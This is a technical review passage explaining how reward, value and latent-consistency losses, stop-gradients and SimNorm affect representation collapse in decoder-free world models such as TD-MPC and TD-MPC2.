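# Reward and value prediction as protection against representation collapse in decoder-free world models

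## World models without a decoder, and how their latent states collapse

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot arm, learns by acting. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and picks an action. It then receives a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. The agent is trained to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

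Some agents learn which actions lead to reward by trial and error alone. Others also learn a world model, a set of neural networks that predict what an action will lead to, and use those predictions to choose what to do. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and most of them have no bearing on the next decision. So an encoder E first turns each observation o into a much shorter vector z = E(o), the latent state. A latent dynamics model d then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

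*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) warns against confusing the latent state with the state of the environment. The position and speed of a cup on a table are part of the environment's state. The encoder computes the latent state from what the agent has observed, and it need not correspond one to one with the environment's state. Two different arrangements of the world can have the same latent state, which is sometimes what a designer wants but sometimes ruins the agent.

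### Planning inside the model

Because the dynamics model can take its own output as its next input, an agent can try out a whole sequence of actions without moving. TD-MPC, which Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, introduced for simulated robots, works this way. The agent encodes the current observation once. It draws 512 random sequences of five actions each, adds a few that a learned policy suggests, and runs every sequence through the dynamics model to get a chain of predicted latent states z₁ to z₅. It then gives each sequence a score:

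R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γ⁴R(z₄, a₄) + γ⁵Q(z₅, a₅)

The network R predicts the reward of a single step. Q predicts the value, which is the discounted sum of all rewards from that point on, so it accounts for the rewards beyond the five steps. The agent keeps the 64 best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats this about six times. It then carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, observes the world again, and starts over.

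This calculation uses only the first image, so the latent state must already contain everything the plan needs to take into account. If the encoder gives a full cup and an empty cup the same vector, searching over action sequences cannot recover the difference.

### With and without a decoder

The older way to make the encoder put useful information into the latent state is to train it with a decoder, a network that turns the latent state back into the observation. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented the standard example, an agent called Dreamer. Dreamer learns its behaviour from imagined sequences of latent states without using decoded images, so the decoder serves only as a source of training signal. This signal is effective because if the encoder gave every image the same latent state, the decoder could produce only one picture for all of them, and the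 reconstruction error would stay high.

Reconstruction error covers every pixel, whether or not the pixel matters. Hansen and colleagues call it inefficient to model everything in the environment, including "irrelevant quantities and visuals such as shading". *R2-Dreamer* (2026) makes the same point about backgrounds, and Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, about visible detail in general: a model that predicts pixels uses much of its capacity on things that make no difference to control. A wall that fills most of the camera image contributes most of the error, while the small object that a robot arm should grasp contributes very little. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) also point out in *TD-MPC2* that predicting raw observations many steps ahead is hard, and that doing it well does not necessarily lead to good control.

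A decoder-free world model drops this requirement. It predicts future latent states, rewards and values, and never reconstructs an observation.

The case for doing so is good but not conclusive. When Hafner and colleagues compared three ways to train Dreamer's latent states, pixel reconstruction did best on most tasks. A contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each latent state to its own image among many others, solved about half of the tasks, and reward prediction alone "was not sufficient". They thought reward prediction should be enough in principle, given a large and varied dataset, but expected the extra signal from observations to help when data is finite and rewards are rare. Seven years later, *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) still describes reconstruction-based models as the gold standard on Crafter, a survival game used as a research benchmark.

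Other comparisons have mixed results. In the original TD-MPC experiments, a loss on latent states gave more consistent results than replacing it with Dreamer's reconstruction objective. On a set of long robot manipulation tasks, however, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that removing the image reconstruction loss made the learned policy improve less. The same paper notes that an earlier model, LeWorldModel, planned better without a decoder, and suggests that planning benefits from a compact latent state and policy learning from a richer one. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A decoder seems at least to preserve some information that the other losses do not, and an agent without one relies on those losses alone to keep information in its latent state.

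### From MuZero to TD-MPC2

The decoder-free line of work that leads to TD-MPC2 starts with MuZero, a game-playing agent introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero is trained to predict the reward, the value and the policy (which move to play), and nothing requires its latent state to match the real state of the game or to allow reconstruction of the screen. It matched AlphaZero, which had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi, but it needed enormous amounts of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traced part of this need to the training signal, because a reward is one number per step and often zero, and value targets are noisy because they rest on the network's own estimates. The paper's agent, EfficientZero, adds a loss that pulls the predicted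 next latent state towards the encoding of the next observation, a target with at least a few hundred numbers in it. After two hours of play per game, it reached 194% of human performance on average across a set of Atari games. TD-MPC applied the combination of reward, value and latent prediction to continuous actions such as joint torques, and replaced MuZero's tree search with the sampling procedure above. TD-MPC2 made the method robust enough to handle 104 control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters, and Hansen and colleagues also trained one network of 317 million parameters on 80 tasks at once.

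EfficientZero added a loss that behaves very differently from reward and value prediction. In TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, this latent consistency loss is the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of the actual next observation. It supplies a great deal of training signal, but used alone it can be reduced to zero by a useless model that encodes every observation as the same latent state and always predicts that state.

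### Three ways to merge situations

An encoder merges two situations when it gives them the same latent state. The harm depends on how many situations it merges and whether anyone needs to tell them apart.

The extreme case is complete collapse, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same latent state. In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025) attribute it to optimising only the latent prediction loss.

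A lost distinction is more limited than complete collapse. The encoder merges two situations that some purpose needs to tell apart, but keeps others separate. Hu shows something close to this. He trained the same encoder on random pushes of a simulated cup, using three common remedies against collapse in turn, and plotted the latent states of the cup at 200 positions, both upright and tipped over. Under all three remedies the latent states stayed spread out, so they had not collapsed completely, but tipped cups were mixed in among upright ones. This is a serious fault for a planner, because an agent can undo a slide of the cup but not a fall. The plots are flat projections of a vector with many more dimensions, so they may hide some separation, and Hu did not test reward or value prediction as a remedy. Still, the plots illustrate how an encoder can pass a test for complete collapse and lose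 a distinction that the planner needs.

Most merging is harmless. A robot arm that has to push a cup to a mark on a table can treat the cup in morning light and in evening light as the same state, and will probably learn faster if it does. Two states are called bisimilar if they give the same rewards now and after every sequence of actions. An encoder can safely merge bisimilar states for an agent that only has to maximize those rewards, because any plan would do equally well from either state. A looser standard, which Zhu calls control sufficiency, requires only that an agent using the latent state can do as well as one with access to the full history of observations and actions.

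Both standards refer to a task, so an encoder that meets them for one task may fail them for another. Suppose the cup has a picture printed on one side. If the reward depends only on where the cup stands, and the cup slides the same way whichever side faces the camera, its rotation is irrelevant and an encoder may drop it. If someone later asks the same agent to turn the picture towards the camera, an encoder that dropped the rotation has lost information the agent now needs.

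### A latent goal and the constant encoder

One way to give an agent a goal is to show it a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns the picture into a target vector, g = E(goal observation), called a latent goal, and the agent looks for actions that bring its own latent state E(o) as close to g as possible. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) plans this way with a world model that has neither a decoder nor a reward. It searches for the action sequence whose last predicted latent state has the smallest squared distance to g. With this method, nobody has to write a reward function for each new task, and one trained model could in principle serve any goal that a camera can capture. TD-MPC's planner, by contrast, ranks sequences by predicted reward and value, so giving it a latent goal uses its latent space in a way that the reward did not train it for.

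The method relies on distance in latent space meaning something, and complete collapse removes that meaning altogether. Take an encoder that outputs the same vector c whatever it receives, and a dynamics model that also outputs c for every action. For any observation o, action a and next observation o′, the latent consistency loss is

‖d(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² = ‖c − c‖² = 0.

No encoder can do better than zero, so by this measure the model is perfect. It predicts the next latent state without error in every situation, including ones that it has never met, because there is only one latent state to predict. Now give the agent a goal. The goal picture goes through the same encoder, so g = c, and the distance from wherever the agent happens to be is

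‖E(o) − g‖² = ‖c − c‖² = 0.

Because the encoder maps every picture to the same latent state c, the distance to the goal is zero before the agent has acted. A controller that stops once the distance is small enough stops immediately. One that plans anyway assigns every action sequence a score of zero, so its choice among them is arbitrary. Pushing the cup to the mark scores the same as pushing it off the table. Choosing a different goal picture does not help, since it also encodes to c.

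Collapse is also easy to miss during training because the loss still goes down. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that without its safeguard against collapse, LeWorldModel's prediction error fell almost to zero while its success at planning dropped.

Losing a single distinction also reduces the distance to zero between situations that differ only in that respect. If the encoder ignores which way the cup faces, a cup with its picture turned away has the same latent state as a goal image with the picture in front, so the agent treats the goal as already reached. The same agent may still work well for goals that concern the cup's position. Planning can also fail when the latent states are not identical. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, observe that an object's position and orientation can remain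 readable from the latent state yet barely affect distances between latent states. A planner that minimises distance will then largely ignore them.

TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 do not necessarily collapse. A constant encoder brings the consistency loss to zero, its minimum, but training may never reach that solution, and neither agent trains on that loss alone. *R2-Dreamer* credits their protection to data augmentation, which shifts training images by a few pixels at random, but this can hardly be the whole explanation. A constant encoder gives a shifted image the same vector as the original, so shifting does not raise its consistency loss. TD-MPC also learned many tasks from joint angles and similar measurements, which have no pixels to shift.

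*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes the removal of pixel reconstruction as a shift to "choosing what anchors the latent state". An anchor is a training loss that an encoder cannot minimise if it merges certain situations, giving them the same latent state. Reconstruction is a broad anchor, because almost any two images that look different must have different latent states for the decoder to reproduce both. The latent consistency loss does not by itself require any two situations to have different latent states, as the constant encoder shows. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 also have reward and value losses, so any protection their training objective offers must involve those. It remains to determine which losses penalise merging, and for which pairs of situations.

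## The losses that train TD-MPC and TD-MPC2

Training lowers a loss by changing a network's weights in small steps. The gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, gives the direction of each step. A loss can therefore keep two situations apart in latent space only if its gradient reaches the encoder's weights. In TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, the gradients of the reward, value and consistency losses reach the encoder, but the gradient of the policy loss does not.

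### One training step

While it acts, the agent stores each observation, action, reward and next observation in a memory called a replay buffer. For training it draws short segments of consecutive steps from this memory, five steps long in TD-MPC and three in TD-MPC2. In the TD-MPC paper, Hansen and colleagues give pseudo-code for what happens to each segment:

1. The encoder turns the first observation into a latent state, z₀ = E(o₀).
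2. R predicts the reward and Q predicts the value, both from z₀ and the action a₀ that the agent took at that moment.
3. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state, z₁ = d(z₀, a₀). The consistency loss compares z₁ with an encoding of o₁, the observation that actually followed.
4. The same predictions and comparisons repeat from z₁, then from z₂, until the segment ends.
5. The agent adds up all the errors and computes the gradient of the total by backpropagation, which works backwards from the errors through every calculation that led to them.

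Step 4 continues from the predicted z₁, not from a fresh encoding of o₁. Later observations only help compute targets, so every prediction in the segment depends on what the encoder extracted from o₀. Suppose o₀ shows a cup near the edge of a table, and the third push knocks it off. The model can predict the fourth reward correctly only if z₀ encodes the cup's position. If it doesn't, backpropagation carries the error through three applications of the dynamics model into the encoder. For tasks with camera input, TD-MPC's observation is a stack of three consecutive frames, so that a single encoding can also capture motion.

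Training on such chains gives R and Q practice on predicted latent states, which is what the planner will feed them.

### The two objectives

For each segment, TD-MPC minimises

L = Σₜ λᵗ [ 0.5 (R(zₜ, aₜ) − rₜ)² + 0.1 (Q(zₜ, aₜ) − yₜ)² + 2 ‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − E⁻(oₜ₊₁)‖² ]

where

yₜ = rₜ + γ Q⁻(z′, π(z′)).

The index t counts the steps of the segment from 0, and rₜ is the reward that the agent received after action aₜ. The constant λ is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before. The pseudo-code takes five steps, of which the first has about 52% of the total weight and the fifth about 3%. The published formula has one more term.

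The superscript minus marks a target network, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the original network's weights. The agent uses target networks to compute training targets. E⁻ is the target encoder and Q⁻ is the target value network. After every second training step, the target weights move 1% of the way towards the current ones. If the current weights stayed fixed, closing half the gap would take about 140 training steps.

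The value target yₜ can't be read directly from the data, because it includes rewards from long after the segment ends. The target therefore adds one observed reward to the value network's own estimate of everything after it, discounted by γ. In the formula, z′ is the latent state of the next observation. The learned policy π supplies the next action, because running the planner for every target would take far too long. The published equation uses the same symbol for z′ as for a predicted latent state, but the pseudo-code computes the target from the real next observation, which keeps the dynamics model's errors out of the target.

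TD-MPC2 minimises

L = Σₜ λᵗ [ 0.1 CE(R(zₜ, aₜ), rₜ) + 0.1 CE(Q(zₜ, aₜ), yₜ) + 20 ‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − sg(E(oₜ₊₁))‖² ]

with λ again 0.5. Here sg is the stop-gradient, which treats a prediction target as fixed, so that training does not move the target towards the prediction. CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far a predicted probability distribution is from a target distribution. TD-MPC2 trains five value networks instead of two. For each target it picks two of the five target copies at random and uses the lower estimate, because value networks trained on their own estimates tend to become too optimistic. When one model learns many tasks, every network also receives a learned vector that identifies the task, which the formula above leaves out.

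| | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 (default size) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency target | Target encoder | Current encoder with stop-gradient |
| Reward and value losses | Squared error | Cross-entropy over 101 bins |
| Latent state | 50 or 100 unconstrained numbers | 512 numbers, normalised by SimNorm |
| Steps per segment | 5 | 3 |
| Reward weight | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value weight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Consistency weight | 2 | 20 |

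TD-MPC takes its consistency targets from a target encoder, while TD-MPC2 takes them from the current encoder with a stop-gradient. Some later papers state incorrectly that both agents use a target encoder. In TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues define a moving average only for the value networks. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) independently wrote out TD-MPC2's training in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for comparing world models, and their loop also ends by updating only the target copies of the value networks. Hansen and colleagues do not mention the switch to the current encoder in the appendix that lists their changes to TD-MPC, which may be how the mistake arose.

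TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 both block the gradient through the target, but TD-MPC2's targets change as soon as the encoder does, while TD-MPC's lag behind it.

### Why TD-MPC2 predicts bins

TD-MPC's squared reward and value errors depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, these errors also grow about tenfold once the networks have adapted, so their squares grow about a hundredfold. The consistency loss does not contain the reward, so it does not change. The reward and value losses therefore become about 100 times larger relative to the consistency loss, although the task is the same. Hansen and colleagues report that TD-MPC's training became unstable on tasks with large rewards.

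TD-MPC2 avoids this by turning the prediction of a number into a choice among 101 bins on a logarithmic scale. R outputs a probability for each bin. The target is also a distribution, which Maes and colleagues write as "two-hot": it divides the probability between the two bins nearest to the true number. If neighbouring bins stand for 0.4 and 0.6, a target of 0.45 puts 75% on 0.4 and 25% on 0.6. The loss is then

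CE = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

where qₖ is the target probability of bin k and pₖ the predicted one. Its size depends on how well the probabilities match and hardly at all on whether the task pays out 1 point or 1,000. The consistency loss remains a squared distance. Binning it would need a full set of bins for each of the 512 numbers in the latent state, and SimNorm already limits how large those numbers can get.

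### How the planner scores a sequence of actions

TD-MPC2 scores an action sequence in the same way as TD-MPC, but over three steps instead of five:

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃).

The final term, called the terminal value, can determine which sequence the planner picks. Suppose γ is 0.99. One sequence shoves the cup quickly and collects a reward of 1 in each of three steps, but leaves the cup about to fall, with a terminal value of 0. Its score is 2.97. A slower sequence collects no reward in the three steps but leaves the cup in a good position, with a terminal value of 50. Its score is 48.5, so the planner picks it. If the encoder and dynamics model gave both final positions the same latent state, Q would give them the same value for the same final action, and the planner would pick the shove.

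In most tasks Q accounts for nearly all of the score. With γ at 0.99 and a steady reward of 1 per step, the total value is 100, and the first three steps contribute 2.97. TD-MPC2 sets γ lower in shorter tasks. For episodes of 100 decisions it uses 0.95, which raises the share from the first three steps to about 14%. These shares somewhat overstate Q's influence on the choice, because a planner only compares sequences, and two sequences can differ more in their immediate rewards than in where they end up. Even so, a planner would perform poorly if its latent state predicted the next few rewards perfectly but contained little of the information Q needs.

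The consistency loss also helps the planner estimate value at the end of a predicted trajectory. In the pseudo-code, a segment of H steps trains Q on z₀ up to z_(H−1), and the last predicted state, z_H, enters only the consistency loss. But the planner uses Q to estimate the value of z_H. That estimate can be sensible only if z_H resembles latent states on which Q was trained, and the consistency loss provides this resemblance by pulling predictions towards encodings of real observations.

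The score is still an estimate, and searching hundreds of sequences for the highest estimate tends to select sequences that the model overrates. Evers (2026), a master's thesis, notes that planners of this type can exploit errors in the dynamics model, the reward model or the value function. Maes and colleagues may have seen this happen when they trained TD-MPC2 on fixed recordings of expert behaviour, without letting it act and correct itself. It succeeded in 12% of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into place and in 4% at a task with a cube, while imitating the expert reached 75% and 84%. They suspect that the planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the dynamics model's predictions were wrong. A fault in their implementation seems less likely, because they also checked it on tasks from the original paper, with the agent learning as it acted.

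### Which gradients reach the encoder

The encoder enters both objectives at two points. It produces z₀, from which all predictions start, and it (or its target copy) produces the consistency targets. Gradients reach the encoder's weights only through z₀. For a reward or value loss ℓₜ at step t, the chain rule gives

∂ℓₜ/∂θ = ∂ℓₜ/∂zₜ · ∂zₜ/∂zₜ₋₁ · … · ∂z₁/∂z₀ · ∂z₀/∂θ

where θ stands for the encoder's weights. Reading from the left, the factors describe how the loss responds to the latent state at step t, how each predicted latent state responds to the one before it, and how z₀ responds to the encoder. At t = 0 the reward and value losses act on z₀ directly, with no dynamics model in between. The consistency loss always passes through the dynamics model at least once, because it compares the model's output with its target.

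All three losses therefore train the encoder. In the introduction to the TD-MPC paper, Hansen and colleagues describe the latent representation as learned "purely from rewards", but their equations do not quite support this. The consistency loss contains no reward, but it has the largest of the three weights and its gradient reaches the encoder along the same path.

The policy loss is the exception. In TD-MPC the policy minimises

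−Σₜ λᵗ Q(zₜ, π(sg(zₜ))),

which means that it learns to pick actions to which Q assigns a high value. TD-MPC2 also encourages some randomness in the policy's actions. Both papers specify that this loss changes only the policy's own weights. There is a good reason for the restriction, although neither paper spells it out. If the policy loss could change the encoder, the encoder could lower it by giving every observation a latent state that Q rates highly. A cup on the floor would then look as promising as a cup on its mark. The loss would reward merging good situations with bad ones.

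A reimplementation can easily lose this restriction. In the pseudo-code of Maes and colleagues, a stop-gradient is applied to the latent state given to the policy but not to the same latent state given to Q, and the policy loss is summed with the other losses. Implemented as written, this would let gradients from the policy loss reach the encoder through Q's input. Their actual code may well prevent this.

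Sending the value loss through the dynamics model and the encoder can also make learning less stable. *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which studied latent prediction on tasks with numerical measurements instead of images, found this effect when the dynamics model and the value function were trained jointly. A designer could block the value gradient before it reaches the encoder. Training might become steadier, but value prediction could then no longer keep the representations of different situations distinct, because its loss would not change the encoder.

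### What the weights do not tell

In TD-MPC the consistency loss has four times the weight of the reward loss and 20 times that of the value loss. In TD-MPC2 it has 200 times the weight of either. These weights multiply quantities measured in different units, so they do not show that latent consistency almost alone determines TD-MPC2's encoder, or that reward and value are too weak to protect it from collapse.

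If a reward network at the start of training gives all 101 bins the same probability, its cross-entropy is ln 101, about 4.6, which adds 0.46 to the objective after multiplying by 0.1. If each of the 512 numbers in a predicted latent state is off by 0.05, the squared distance is 512 × 0.0025 = 1.28. Multiplying by 20 gives a consistency term of 25.6, about 55 times the reward term. If the code averages the 512 squared errors instead of summing them, the same error contributes only 0.05, about a ninth of the reward term. The equations for both TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 show a sum, but the pseudo-code for TD-MPC takes the average.

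The size of a loss is also a poor guide to the size of its gradient. If a reward target is split evenly between two bins, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, but the gradient is zero because no change could improve the prediction. With a squared error, both the loss and its gradient shrink to zero as the prediction improves. The ranking of the three losses can therefore change during training even though the weights stay fixed.

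The gradient of the reward loss has to pass through the reward network to reach the encoder, and little of it may get through. In an extreme case, TD-MPC initializes all weights in the last layer of R and Q to zero to avoid biased predictions early on, so the predictions do not depend on the latent state at first. In the first update, the encoder therefore receives no gradient from reward or value, and only the consistency loss changes it. From the second update on, the last layers have begun to change, and reward and value gradients can reach the encoder.

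Finding out which loss dominates would require measuring the gradient of each loss at the encoder, at several points in training. Hansen and colleagues plot how large the gradients of TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 become during training, but they do not break them down by loss. Under TD-MPC2's objective, gradients from the reward and value losses can reach the encoder, but it remains unclear how strongly they shape it compared with the consistency loss.

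### What SimNorm does to the latent state

TD-MPC puts no limits on its latent state, so the 50 or 100 numbers can take any value. TD-MPC2 passes the output of both the encoder and the dynamics model through a step that Hansen and colleagues call SimNorm, short for simplicial normalisation. It divides the 512 numbers into 64 groups of eight and applies a softmax to each group. If x₁ to x₈ are the raw numbers in a group, the normalised ones are

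gⱼ = exp(xⱼ/τ) / (exp(x₁/τ) + … + exp(x₈/τ)).

Every gⱼ is positive, and the eight in a group sum to 1. The temperature τ, which TD-MPC2 sets to 1, controls how evenly a group spreads its total. A low temperature pushes each group towards a single 1 and seven 0s, and a high one towards eight equal numbers. (An appendix to the paper has these two extremes the wrong way round.)

Hansen and colleagues introduced SimNorm to prevent exploding gradients. By the chain rule above, a gradient from the end of a segment contains one factor for each pass through the dynamics model. If every pass doubles the effect of a small change, five passes multiply it by 32, and a model that amplifies more strongly can produce updates large enough to make training fail. SimNorm counters this by keeping the latent state within fixed bounds, however often the dynamics model is applied. With τ at 1, a softmax also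 passes on at most half of any small change in its inputs, although the layers before it can still amplify.

The evidence that TD-MPC2 trains more stably than TD-MPC is good. On some simple walking tasks TD-MPC's learning diverged while TD-MPC2's did not, and across five tasks TD-MPC's gradients were prone to explode while TD-MPC2's stayed level. That comparison covers only one training run per task. It also doesn't isolate the effect of SimNorm, because it compares complete agents and TD-MPC2 also normalises the layers inside its networks and uses cross-entropy losses. Hansen and colleagues therefore varied the normalisation while keeping the rest of TD-MPC2 the same. They did this on three of the hardest tasks (a running dog, a walking humanoid and a robot arm that picks up 74 different objects) and on a larger model trained on 80 tasks. They conclude that all their changes contributed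 meaningfully, and they call SimNorm "essential to the training stability of TD-MPC2". These experiments measured how well the agents performed but did not test whether different situations kept different latent states.

The sum of squares within a group is smallest when all eight numbers are 1/8, which gives 8 × 1/64 = 1/8. It approaches its upper limit of 1 as one number approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. Over 64 groups, the sum of squares therefore lies between 8 and 64, so the length of the whole vector lies between √8 ≈ 2.83 and 8.

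SimNorm prevents one form of collapse, in which the whole latent space shrinks to the zero vector. An unconstrained encoder like TD-MPC's can reduce the consistency loss by shrinking its latent states. If the encoder and the dynamics model both divide their outputs by ten, the loss falls to a hundredth of its value without any better prediction, and R and Q can compensate with larger weights. In the limit, the encoder maps every observation to the zero vector. Under SimNorm, every latent state has a length of at least 2.83.

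But the minimum length applies to each latent state, not to the distance between two of them. If an encoder outputs the same number in all 512 dimensions for every observation, SimNorm turns each entry into 1/8. The resulting latent states are identical and have length 2.83, which SimNorm allows, so a constant encoder with a consistency loss of zero is still possible. SimNorm cannot prevent this because it processes each latent state separately, while detecting collapse requires comparing the latent states of different observations.

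## Why latent consistency alone does not rule out collapse

A constant encoder has a latent consistency loss of zero, even with the target network in TD-MPC or the stop-gradient in TD-MPC2. Training may not reach this minimum, because gradient descent starts from random weights and can converge elsewhere. Several agents have learned well with losses of this kind, and the usual explanation is that blocking the gradient through the target keeps training away from collapse.

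### What the stop-gradient changes

The encoder produces both the input and the target of each prediction. Suppose a robot drops a cup, which lands upright or on its side with equal probability, and the encoder represents the result as 1 for upright and −1 for tipped. The best prediction before the drop is 0, and the squared error is 1 however the cup lands. If the encoder changes the two numbers to 0.5 and −0.5, the error falls to 0.25. If it represents both outcomes as 0, the error is zero. Without a stop-gradient, training easily reaches this solution, because the gradient moves the target and the prediction towards each other.

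A stop-gradient blocks the gradient through the target. The encoder's weights then change only to make its encoding of the earlier observation better for predicting the target, and no gradient directly moves the latents of the upright and tipped cup closer together. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Bridging State and History Representations*. When outcomes are random, a model that correctly predicts the average next latent state is a stationary point of training with a stop-gradient, but not necessarily without one.

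A stop-gradient on the targets gives incomplete protection, because the same weights encode both observations. An update that improves the starting latent also changes the targets, and could make them more alike as a side effect. If the encoder is already constant and the dynamics model predicts that constant, the error is zero. The gradient is then also zero, with or without a stop-gradient, so training on this loss alone leaves the encoder constant. A target network only adds a delay, because its weights soon match those of an encoder that has stopped changing.

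### A linear model that cannot collapse

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, found a simplified setting in which they could prove that the encoder does not collapse. The environment has n states, and the agent follows a fixed policy. There are no rewards. The encoder is a table Φ with one row per state and k columns. Each row is the latent state of one environment state, and each column lists the values that one of the k latent numbers takes across all states. If x is a list of n numbers with a 1 in the place of the current state and 0 elsewhere, the latent state is z = Φᵀx. The predictor is a k × k matrix W, and for a next state y the prediction error is

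e = Wz − sg(Φᵀy).

The loss is the mean of ‖e‖² over transitions. The proof also assumes that W is always the best possible predictor for the current encoder and that the encoder moves in infinitely small steps. The proof has four steps.

1. Because W is the best predictor, the loss has no slope with respect to W, which means that mean(z eᵀ) = 0. The errors that remain are uncorrelated with the latent state.
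2. The gradient for the encoder is G = 2 mean(x eᵀ) W.
3. Multiplying by Φᵀ turns x into z, so ΦᵀG = 2 mean(z eᵀ) W. By step 1, this is zero.
4. Training moves Φ in the direction −G, so ΦᵀΦ changes at the rate −(ΦᵀG + GᵀΦ), which is also zero.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. Its entries are the inner products of the columns of Φ, which determine the columns' lengths and the angles between them. Because these stay fixed, training can only rotate the columns together, and two columns that start out different can't become the same.

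Rotating the encoder's columns cannot produce a constant encoder if the latent state has at least two numbers and the columns do not all start out on the same line. A constant encoder repeats one row n times, so each column is a single number repeated n times, and all such columns lie on the same line. A rotation preserves the angles between columns, so it cannot bring them onto one line.

Without the stop-gradient, the gradient in the same algebra has an extra term, and the rate of change of ΦᵀΦ becomes −4 mean(e eᵀ). The sum of the squared column lengths then falls at a rate of four times the current loss, so the encoder keeps shrinking until the loss reaches zero. It shrinks fastest along the directions that are hardest to predict, which in the dropped-cup example are the ones that separate upright from tipped.

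Tang and colleagues checked both conditions on 100 randomly generated environments, using two latent numbers to represent each state. The two columns stayed close to perpendicular with a stop-gradient and the best predictor. When they removed the stop-gradient, or kept it and added random noise to the predictor, the columns began to align.

Ni and colleagues extend the theorem to settings closer to a real agent. Their encoder is a linear function of the last few observations and actions, and their predictor also receives the current action. The extension also covers target networks. The derivation above suggests why, since it requires only that no gradient passes through the target, wherever the target comes from. In tests on two classic small problems, one with hidden information, the similarity between the columns stayed several orders of magnitude lower with a stop-gradient or a target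 network than without either.

In this version, though, the preserved quantity describes the encoder's weights, and an encoder with well-separated weights can still give every image it receives the same latent state. This happens, for example, if a few hundred pixels in the camera view are always white and each latent number reads a different one of them. The columns of the weight matrix are then perpendicular, but the latent state never changes. The theorem does not imply that training leads to such an encoder, but it does not rule it out either.

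### How TD-MPC2 departs from the assumptions

TD-MPC2's networks are nonlinear, so separated weights do not guarantee separated latent states. SimNorm alone can make the states nearly identical. Suppose the first raw number in a group of eight is 20 higher than the other seven for one observation and 25 higher for another. After the softmax, both groups are almost exactly a 1 and seven 0s, and their first numbers differ by less than 0.00000002.

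The predictor is also not optimal for the current encoder. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 update the encoder and the dynamics model together, one step at a time, so the encoder keeps changing before the dynamics model has fully adapted to it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the assumption of an optimal predictor may hold approximately in practice because the predictor is often a smaller network than the encoder and so can learn faster. In TD-MPC, however, the predictor is the larger network for tasks with numerical measurements. For a simulated walker, the layer sizes that Hansen and colleagues list give about 19,000 weights in the encoder and about 317,000 in the dynamics model. A larger network is not always slower to train, but the argument from a smaller predictor does not apply to these tasks.

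Real training steps have a finite size. If the linear model's other assumptions hold, a step of size η changes ΦᵀΦ to ΦᵀΦ + η²GᵀG. The added term can't be negative in any direction, so the encoder does not shrink. But it can grow much faster in some directions than in others, which makes its columns more alike relative to their length. This may explain why Tang and colleagues saw partial collapse in experiments with finite learning rates, although the encoder still captured some of the environment's structure.

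TD-MPC2 trains with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so that all weights move at similar speeds. This breaks step 4, which requires the encoder to move exactly along the gradient. For example, a column (2, 1) and a gradient (1, −2) have inner product 2 − 2 = 0, so a small step along the gradient leaves the column's length unchanged. Early in training, Adam turns this gradient into roughly (1, −1). The inner product is now 1, and a small step in the opposite direction shortens the column. With other numbers, the step could lengthen the column. Adam therefore removes the conserved quantity that prevented collapse, though it does not necessarily cause collapse.

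Finally, both theorems leave out reward and value losses. Ni and colleagues say that they have no convergence analysis for training that combines these losses with latent consistency, and that their results may not hold beyond linear models.

In nonlinear networks, they measured the rank of the latent states, which is the number of independent directions that a batch of latent states spans. A constant encoder has a rank of at most 1. The experiment used four simulated robots and latent states of 50 numbers. The encoders started at full rank, but the rank fell sharply when gradients could pass through the target. It fell less with a stop-gradient or a target network, and those agents also earned more reward. The gap was larger for robots with more measurements. These agents also trained the encoder on a value loss, so the experiment compares ways of adding a consistency loss to value learning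 and does not test the consistency loss alone.

The results on 20 small navigation puzzles are less reassuring for TD-MPC2. In these puzzles, the agent saw only part of its surroundings and received a reward only on success. The rank held up with a target encoder but fell during training with a plain stop-gradient, which TD-MPC2 uses, although it stayed higher than without any stop-gradient. The theorem applies equally to both methods, so something outside its assumptions must account for the difference. A slowly moving target may give the predictor time to catch up, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. Unlike TD-MPC2, the version of the agent tested here used recurrent networks and had no SimNorm or reward prediction, so TD-MPC2 may not lose rank in the same way.

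### Which information survives

Even where the linear theorem holds exactly, it fixes only the lengths of Φ's columns and the angles between them. Many encoders share the same ΦᵀΦ, and they can keep very different information.

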